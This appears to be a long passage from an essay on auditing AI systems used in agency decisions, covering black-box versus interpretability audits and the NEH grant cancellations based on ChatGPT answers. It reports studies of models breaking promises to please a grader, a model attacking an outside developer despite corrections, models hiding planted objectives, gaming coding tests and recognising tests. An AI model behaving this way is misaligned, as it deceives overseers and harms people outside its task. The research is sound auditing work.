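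Caputo raises the objection that judges would once again be reviewing paperwork. They would know that the agency had a thick dossier on how it tests models, but not whether the model decided the flood claim properly. Caputo concedes that this objection would have force against a system that relied on procedure alone. The reply is mostly that an agency can design an audit once and reuse it across many decisions, so oversight should take fewer resources relative to the complexity of what it covers. If it does not, Caputo accepts that the dossier will be one more layer of procedure and the proposal will have failed.

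A better reply is that other people can repeat an audit. Nobody could rerun Secretary Wallace's reading of the stockyards evidence to see whether he had considered it. But if the agency reports that names make no difference to flood claims, the farmer's expert can test that, given access to the same version of the model. Without that access, the court has to trust the agency's account of its own testing, and a union suing the Social Security Administration has already shown what can go wrong when the defendant compiles the record. So I think the presumption should depend on whether outsiders can rerun the tests, not only on whether the agency documented them. Caputo partly addresses this by suggesting that judges let challengers' experts see confidential material under a protective order.

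### Can behavior reveal a motive?

Changing a fact in a claim, such as the claimant's name, shows whether that fact affects the decision, but pretext is harder to detect. An official who wants to save money and one who wants to apply the rules will both refuse weak claims, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by those refusals. The investigator needs a case in which the two motives lead to different decisions.

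Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research built such cases for language models. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

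Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but left out how any model had behaved, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate.

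Both copies then took a coding test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, neither of which had received safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
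|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Its ordinary output would not have shown this if the grader had happened to reward honesty.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and tested whether they could tell which was which. They mostly could, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tried the method on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when another group trained them. In one, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the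 other, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

This is good evidence that behavior can reveal a motive, at least in a limited sense. It shows whose wishes a model follows when they conflict, but not whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The promise result comes from one family of models, most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and a gap of zero might only mean that the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs. Besides outputs and logs, the method requires retraining the model, though not reading its internals. An outside auditor can retrain it only with the developer's help.

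AISI used a method that needs less access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the log from the most serious run in the July incident, in which the model attacked an outside software developer. The model had written that its target was a simulated character. If it attacked because it believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

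During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before a key step in the attack, adding up to 16 facts indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of correction, from no added facts to all 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the target.

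After about four corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 corrections. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The attack therefore does not seem to have depended on the stated reason, although the explicit instruction made a large difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

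Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

The researchers also built 100 other simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and six other models in 0 to 8 percent.

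These figures are hard to interpret because some models appeared to recognize the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test, so Astra's 32 percent could be too high. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The researchers could not tell whether these models had improved or had behaved well because they thought someone was watching. They also identified such suspicions largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behavior.

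An audit of flood claims is less prone to this problem. The auditor can change the name on a real application and slip it into the agency's ordinary workload, where it looks much like any other file. But to test for rare and dangerous conduct, the auditor has to invent an opportunity for it, and a capable model may notice that the opportunity is fake.

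## The case for inspecting an AI system's internal computation

Two AI systems that screen farmers' flood claims could reach the same decisions in different ways. One calculates what share of the expected harvest a farmer lost and refuses any claim below 35 percent. The other checks only whether the file contains a damage schedule, a form that inspectors have always attached when they found a loss of 35 percent or more. Both systems write the same explanation, that the loss did or did not reach the threshold. An auditor runs them on 1,000 past claims, and their decisions match on every one. When the agency abolishes the form the next year, the first system works as before but the second refuses every claim.

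Before the form disappeared, nothing in the outputs or logs distinguished the two systems. Paired testing would have exposed the difference if the auditor had removed the schedule from some files, but the auditor would first have had to suspect that the schedule mattered, because nobody can test every combination of facts. A claim with just 40 yes-or-no facts would have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take roughly 35 years.

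Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. By a common rule of thumb, an auditor who finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen claims can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3 percent for 1,000 claims. But this holds only if future claims resemble the ones in the sample, and they stop resembling them once the agency abolishes the form.

The two systems' computations differed all along, so someone able to read them could have found the problem before any farmer suffered from it.

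### The argument for more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to argue for giving auditors more access. At the time, outside auditors of the most advanced models could mostly just send queries and read the answers. The paper argues that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about such a system without further assumptions. A test can prove that a flaw exists, but passing it proves little about untested cases. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because it may say it added two numbers by the method taught in school when it computed the sum another way.

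Some of the proposed auditing methods are stress tests that require access to a model's internals but not an understanding of what the numbers inside it mean. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model hardest toward a failure, instead of searching blindly. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

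Their case for interpretability is more ambitious. They imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot will tailor its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can question the chatbot and look for signs of pandering in its answers. But it would be stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's internal numbers whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. In the flood case, changing the name on a file does not rule out that the model infers a farmer's race from an address or a letter from a church. Inspecting the internal numbers could address that worry, because if they carry no trace of race, the model cannot be acting on it. In practice, it is hard to establish that no trace exists, because a classifier may miss one that a better classifier would detect.

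Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Companies worry that auditors will leak their models, so they proposed letting auditors run tests on a company's servers without copying anything, or work in secure rooms on its premises.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends a more modest requirement. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and notes that black-box tests work on any model design, carry less risk than deeper access, and measure how the system would actually behave. It leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, and the choice between them in practice depends on whether the extra access helps auditors find things they would otherwise miss.

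### From detecting a concept to changing it

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether race affects flood refusals. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in the model's internal numbers. The auditor collects 2,000 old claims from farmers whose race the agency recorded, runs each through the model, and saves the list of numbers *h* from one stage of the computation. A computer then searches for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w·h + b* positive for Black farmers and negative for white farmers. The auditor tests the probe on claims not used to build it. If it is right 95 percent of the time, that stage of the computation contains information about race.

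Finding information in a model's computation does not show that the model used it to reach a decision. A model that has to copy the farmer's address into a letter must carry the address through its computation, and the address may reveal the farmer's race even if the decision does not depend on it. Similarly, an official's file can include a photograph of the farmer that had no influence on the refusal.

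A probe also finds only the concept the auditor thought of. To look more widely, researchers break the model's activity into features. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of numbers as a sum of patterns from a very long catalogue:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *a* is the amount of it present. For any given text, nearly every *a* is zero. Researchers label a feature, for example as "drought" or "late paperwork," by reading the passages that activate it. The features may include something nobody had thought to look for. But each label is a guess from examples, and an active feature may still have no effect on the decision.

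To find out whether a feature affects decisions, the auditor has to change it. Suppose one feature responds to anything that suggests a farmer is Black. The auditor takes 200 refused claims in which the feature was active, sets it to zero, and lets the rest of the computation run. Thirty refusals become approvals. As a check, the auditor does the same with other features of similar strength, one at a time, and each typically changes two decisions. The claims, the model and the random settings are the same in every run, so changing the feature reversed the 30 refusals. The test is like changing the name on an application, except that one change inside the model can cover every clue to the farmer's race in the file.

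This kind of experiment has its own weaknesses. The feature may represent something besides race, such as region. Setting it to zero may put the model in a state that no real claim would produce. If no decisions change, the model may be reaching the same answers in another way.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can score an audit only if they already know what it should find, so some plant a fault in a model and ask others to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, an automated grader that imitates human preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing about fifty strange biases in these graders, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places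 and chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from the graders.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's training data and its weights, which are the values set during training. Their methods included looking for features with a sparse autoencoder, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages.

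The result is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show that access to the internals produced it. The same teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the biases, and the sparse autoencoder learned its features partly from those documents. An auditor of a commercial model might not find the misconduct described in the training data.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3, an openly available model, and used a sparse autoencoder that had never processed the planted documents. Two black-box techniques had partly worked on the original model. When researchers prompted that model to write the user's next message, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the graders' biases. When they had it complete a passage about an assistant behaving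 strangely, 11.4 percent did. Both techniques almost always failed on the new model after the researchers trained it to conceal its objective.

The researchers did find one internal feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, the same feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label might have meant little to an auditor. No team tried to use the feature, and the researchers don't know whether it would have exposed the objective.

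### White-box and black-box tools compared

A human team can play this game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Later experiments have therefore used AI agents as auditors. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The four models with the same behavior were trained by different methods. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behavior was right.

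| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of an answer, with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Altering the internals to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

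White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models most effectively trained in concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Altering the internals to encourage honesty did the most damage, because it often made models confess to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent then followed false leads.

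The black-box tools did better in this comparison, partly because the agent often failed to use what the white-box tools found. One model habitually faked its way past coding tests, and its active features included one for the input format of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might have followed the clue. On the other hand, behaviors planted by brief extra training tend to leave clear traces in a model's internals, so white-box tools may do even worse on faults that arise naturally.

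In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 attempts, so the names had caused it. The researchers collected thousands of results like this and asked other AI models to predict which edits would change a behavior. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internals. None of the tools improved the predictions.

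The tools' reports usually mentioned the cause and the behavior but almost never linked them. Reports from one tool, which describes a model's internal numbers in ordinary language, explicitly stated the link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. This is to be expected from tools that only read. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors alter anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on readings alone, not against interventions. But it also shows that editing prompts is a strong alternative, since a full investigation by that method cost about one or two dollars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats the lack of clear gains for auditing agents as an open problem.

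*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers the best clue to where white-box tools might be needed. The researchers planted biases in medical models and had an agent look for them. The more often a model's written reasoning used the bias openly, the more often the agent found it with black-box tools alone (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor can read a bias in the log if the model writes it down. The hard cases are models that leave the bias out of their written reasoning, as a model with a well-hidden pretext would.

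### How much of a model researchers can read

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a single number that rises or falls with the input. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, became active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to try to separate these mixed responses.

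That view is now disputed. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with learned features. They used neurons directly to trace circuits, the chains of units that produce an answer.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. Cammarata treated the positive and negative activity of each neuron in an open model, Qwen3-32B, separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working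 hypothesis and accepts that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's view more strictly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model and gave them to an AI judge, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. They also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

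Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output toward "John" for two questions that otherwise have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other parts of the model, so their evidence is more than correlational. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

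The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), contains one of the best practical arguments for white-box audits. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for cyberattacks, and can then test it with questions and see its scores fall. But most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap examined appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped explain how. An auditor who relied on the test scores would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in retrained models, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

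### What an inspection can get wrong

Researchers may understand most of a model and still miss the part that matters. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models to see how many neurons each needed to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each fragment of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have far more neurons. If even 2 percent of those were unexplained, as in Cammarata's most favorable estimate for a different model, about 5,700 unexplained neurons would contribute to every fragment of a refusal letter, and some of them might encode a rule about one county. This matters most for the assurance Casper and colleagues hoped for, because an auditor who wants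 to show that a model never considers race has to account for the whole model.

Readings can also look convincing when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they analyzed the scans with the usual statistical methods, the scans appeared to show brain activity related to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose values are random. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. The auditor could build the same flood probe on an untrained copy of the model. If that probe also detects race 95 percent of the time, the first result reflects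 information in the claims and not anything the model learned.

Judges would have particular trouble with this evidence because they cannot tell whether an expert has labeled a feature correctly, and each side may hire an expert who labels it differently. Caputo acknowledges that interpretability takes technical expertise and that researchers disagree about when its results are meaningful. Under Caputo's proposal, a court would check that someone had carried out an appropriate analysis and that technical reviewers had examined it, much as courts now handle the science behind an agency's decision. This is workable, but the judge would again be reviewing procedure.

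Interventions may suit courts better because their results can be counted. If switching off one feature reverses 30 of 200 refusals and switching off similar features reverses two, the opposing expert can repeat the experiment and the judge can follow the result, even if the experts disagree about what to call the feature.

### Caputo on reviewing substance

Caputo speculates that courts might eventually be able to review the substance of a decision and not just its paperwork. Agencies have to keep records and give reasons partly because nobody can examine an official's thinking. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not really know why they refused it, and experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review whatever their reasoning was. A model's computation can at least be inspected. Interpretability might reveal activity associated with pretext, or confirm that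 a model had considered an alternative proposed in a public comment. If the methods became reliable, courts could relax some procedures that exist only because direct review was impossible. Caputo would keep the procedures that let the public take part.

If inspecting an AI system's internal computation worked, it would show directly whether the system considered the evidence, which is proof the *Morgan* cases kept litigants from getting about human officials. It would also make a contrived reason, like the one in the census dispute, easier to expose.

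However, a model can consider evidence without the evidence changing its decision. Suppose an auditor removes all trace of the photographs from the model's computation and the refusal stands. The model may have ignored the photographs, or it may have taken them into account and still reached the same decision. To tell these apart, the auditor could substitute photographs of a completely ruined crop and see whether the decision changes. This test requires no access to the model's internals.

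Inspecting the model could explain why it recommended refusing the claim, but the official who signs the refusal may have followed the recommendation for a different reason, or without reading it.

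## What a court learned when officials used ChatGPT to cancel grants

In early April 2025, holders of more than 1,400 federal humanities grants received letters canceling them. The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), but he had not written them or typed his signature. He also did not know that ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons for choosing those grants. The grant holders learned this only because they sued and a judge refused to accept the government's first version of the administrative record.

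### How officials chose the grants

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave it a slow process for awarding money. Outside experts review each application, the staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chairperson decides. The agency almost never took a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

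In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology." NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12 two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. According to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, neither man had any experience in government or in awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "equality" and "melting pot," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

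Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation, and keep the answer under 120 characters, or about twenty words. He did this for 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026).

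He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. One of the projects was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, and its explanation restated the description and added the tag "#DEI." Another was a scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. ChatGPT connected this to DEI too, saying it would help people understand Roman history and law.

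The question made mistakes like these likely, because nearly any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity. A model given only a few lines of description also has little information to judge by.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to decide which grants to end. On April 1 McDonald emailed Fox to ask him to spare the projects whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision." Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected this request. About 40 of the grants survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

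Fox sent the letters himself, from an address outside the agency. One version said that the NEH was redirecting its money to the president's agenda and that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, though nobody had checked whether any recipient had complied. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

### From 27 documents to more than 3,700

Three scholarly associations sued in May 2025, as did the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders. Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, handled the cases together. In July she temporarily blocked the cancellations, ruling that they had probably violated freedom of speech. The plaintiffs had not yet convinced her that DOGE probably lacked authority to make them. She then had little information about DOGE's role and none about ChatGPT.

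The government then filed 27 documents as its administrative record, all generated by the NEH. They did not show how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria, or what information those people used. None of them mentioned AI.

On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the "whole record" and ordered the government to complete it. She defined the record as everything the decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered," a definition she took from the trial court's 2018 ruling in *Oceana*, a fisheries case. The D.C. Circuit later held in that case that deliberative documents are normally outside the record, but its rulings do not bind a judge in New York.

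Four days later, McMahon issued a more detailed order in *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), after finding that the government had not made "a good faith review" of the files of everyone involved. She gave the government until January 16 to produce the documents and until January 30 to make four officials available for questioning (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The Authors Guild v. NEH*, 2026).

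In her remark about "good faith," McMahon was criticizing the search for documents, not the motive for the cancellations. When she explained the order in May 2026, she relied on the gaps in the file rather than the bad-faith exception. She compared the case to *Department of Commerce*, the census case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived explanation. The comparison is a little loose, because the justices thought the trial judge should have had the record completed before allowing officials to be questioned, whereas McMahon ordered both at once.

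The judge had another basis for allowing discovery, because the plaintiffs also brought constitutional claims, and some courts allow ordinary discovery on those. She had already ruled that the case would not be limited to the administrative record, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. So it is hard to say how much discovery she would have allowed if the case had rested on the Administrative Procedure Act alone.

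The government missed deadlines but eventually handed over about 3,700 more documents and a list of those it was withholding as privileged. In February McMahon wrote on one of the plaintiffs' motions, "I am not interested in further argument. Produce the documents now."

The documents showed the prompt, ChatGPT's answers, the keyword searches and the role of DOGE. The testimony added facts that nobody had written down, such as McDonald's ignorance of ChatGPT and Fox's uncertainty about what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers. McDonald also conceded that some of the rationales made no sense. His testimony about who had been in charge was less useful. He claimed to have been "the final decider," but McMahon rejected this because McDonald's own email from April 1 contradicted it. As in the Memphis highway case, documents allowed the judge to catch a witness's mistaken account.

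The new evidence changed the case, but not all of it.

| Claim | July 2025, on the early evidence | May 2026, after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellations violated freedom of speech | Likely to succeed | Won |
| DOGE had no authority to make them | Not yet shown | Won |
| They violated equal protection | Not yet brought | Won |
| They violated the Administrative Procedure Act | Likely to succeed, because of the free speech violation | Not decided |

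The free speech claim was strong from the start, which opponents of wide discovery could cite in their favor. The government never disputed that it had canceled grants because of their perceived connection to DEI, since it believed the president had ordered this. Because the motive was known, this is a weaker example of exposed pretext than the census case. The plaintiffs still needed to learn how the officials had sorted the grants and who had made the decisions. Without those facts, they would have had a much weaker case on authority and probably no equal protection claim based on ChatGPT's answers.

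### Whose classifications were they?

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026, without a trial. She found that the officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing a viewpoint and by targeting grants for their association with the Biden administration. She also found that they had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick grants. She held that DOGE had no power to cancel NEH grants, because Congress gave authority over them to the agency's chairperson.

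McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court had issued emergency orders in two other grant disputes that cast doubt on whether a trial court could hear such claims, and the plaintiffs could win without those claims. The case is therefore not a precedent on whether relying on a chatbot is arbitrary and capricious, for example when an agency uses ChatGPT carelessly to apply a lawful criterion.

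The government suggested that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's old catchphrase that blamed the devil for bad behavior, and to lawyers blaming a chatbot for the fake cases in their briefs. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument." Officials had written the question and set the criterion, and Fox had pasted ChatGPT's explanations into his spreadsheets word for word. The government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She concluded that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

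This seems right. Otherwise, an agency could escape the Constitution by handing its forbidden decisions to a machine, and the less its officials checked the results, the safer they would be. Her reasoning was also easier to apply because Fox had defended the results under oath. One of the canceled grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. ChatGPT's explanation was that the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed that this made the film a DEI project, saying, "It's focused on a singular race."

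His endorsement mattered less for equal protection because McMahon thought the officials had openly classified grants by race. Courts examine such classifications very strictly, whatever the motive. Under *Arlington Heights*, by contrast, a challenger to a neutral-looking decision has to prove a discriminatory purpose. The evidence she cited included the keyword list and hundreds of ChatGPT explanations based on a project's connection with a race, sex or other protected group.

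She also compared two projects for veterans. ChatGPT connected a discussion series on Chinese American veterans to DEI, and the government canceled it. ChatGPT made no such connection for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. Her comparison resembles the paired test an auditor might run on flood claims, but it is much less controlled because the projects differed in more than race. A better test would have been to change only the words "Chinese American" in the first description and ask ChatGPT the same question again.

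Fox had asked ChatGPT for explanations, so the plaintiffs did not need a better test. If he had asked only for yes or no, they would have had 1,162 answers with no stated grounds. They might still have shown a pattern, but they would have needed statistics or reruns.

### What the judge could not find out

This case is close to ideal for people who favor auditing AI by its outputs and logs. The prompt, the answers and evidence of what officials did with them were enough to decide it. Nobody examined the internal computation of the model behind ChatGPT, and a lawyer who wanted to would have needed OpenAI's cooperation.

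But McMahon could not explain why ChatGPT had connected Roman law to DEI. She thought it might have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants, and then "supplied 'rationales' simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand." She was guessing from the poor quality of the explanations and from what courts have learned about chatbots inventing things.

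The guess may be wrong. ChatGPT could have picked up a pattern from repeated requests if Fox put many descriptions into one conversation. If he began a new conversation for each grant, or used software that did so, it would normally have had only one description to work from. McMahon did not say which he had done. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, since a model that takes "at all" literally will find some connection in most projects. ChatGPT did not always answer yes, as the West Texas project shows, but that fits either explanation.

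The short explanations don't settle the matter either. Fox had told ChatGPT to put the yes or no first. A language model writes in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer that came before it. Unless the version he used had reasoned in writing before it answered, each explanation was literally a post hoc rationalization, although ChatGPT produced it a moment after the answer and not for a lawsuit.

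An investigator could test most of this without looking inside the model. They could run the descriptions again in separate conversations, drop the words "at all," supply a definition of DEI, and see which change turned the most answers from yes to no. They would need the same version of the model, which McMahon's opinion does not identify.

None of this affected the outcome, because the legal questions were about the officials. They had adopted the explanations as their own, so it did not matter whether the explanations described what had happened inside ChatGPT.

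Suppose the farm agency asks a model a lawful question, such as whether each flood claim meets the 35 percent threshold, and the model refuses more Black farmers without mentioning race. Under McMahon's reasoning, the agency is responsible for the refusals. But the farmer would have no explanation that mentioned race and no official who defended using it, and would have to prove that race had affected the model's answers. The obvious first test would be to change the names on the files and see whether the answers change. Inspecting the model's internals would be most useful if such tests gave no clear answer and the agency could not explain a remaining gap.

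### Will the logs exist next time?

The evidence about ChatGPT survived largely because Fox kept the grant descriptions, the prompt and the answers together in a spreadsheet, and copied the explanations into later versions that he sent to other people.

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a private messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves, so some of their messages were lost. McDonald testified that his disappeared after "a matter of days," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalize the government for the loss. She criticized the officials' practices but refused, because the plaintiffs had won anyway and had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. She called the existing evidence "damning enough." In a closer case, the same deletions might have caused the plaintiffs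 to lose a claim.

Federal law requires agencies to keep records of their decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an undated memorandum to the heads of agencies, covers how that duty applies to prompts, outputs and audit trails, which are logs of a person's queries and results. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on what people do with it, including whether the agency relied on it in making a decision, shared it with others, or saved it in its own systems.

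Under this approach, Fox's spreadsheet seems clearly to be a federal record, because he used it to choose grants and circulated its contents. It is less clear whether the original conversations on OpenAI's servers are records. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" material on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. The agency generally receives it only when someone downloads or captures it and uses it for official purposes. If an employee turns on an audit trail only as a memory aid, and nobody shares it or bases a decision on it, the trail is probably a personal file that the employee may delete.

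Even a prompt that counts as a federal record may not last long. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days and which serve no legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need them. They can destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, once that later record exists. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether a farmer's photographs support a claim, then asks it to draft the refusal letter. The agency could plausibly call the prompts intermediary, because they were used to create the letter, and delete them before the farmer has read it.

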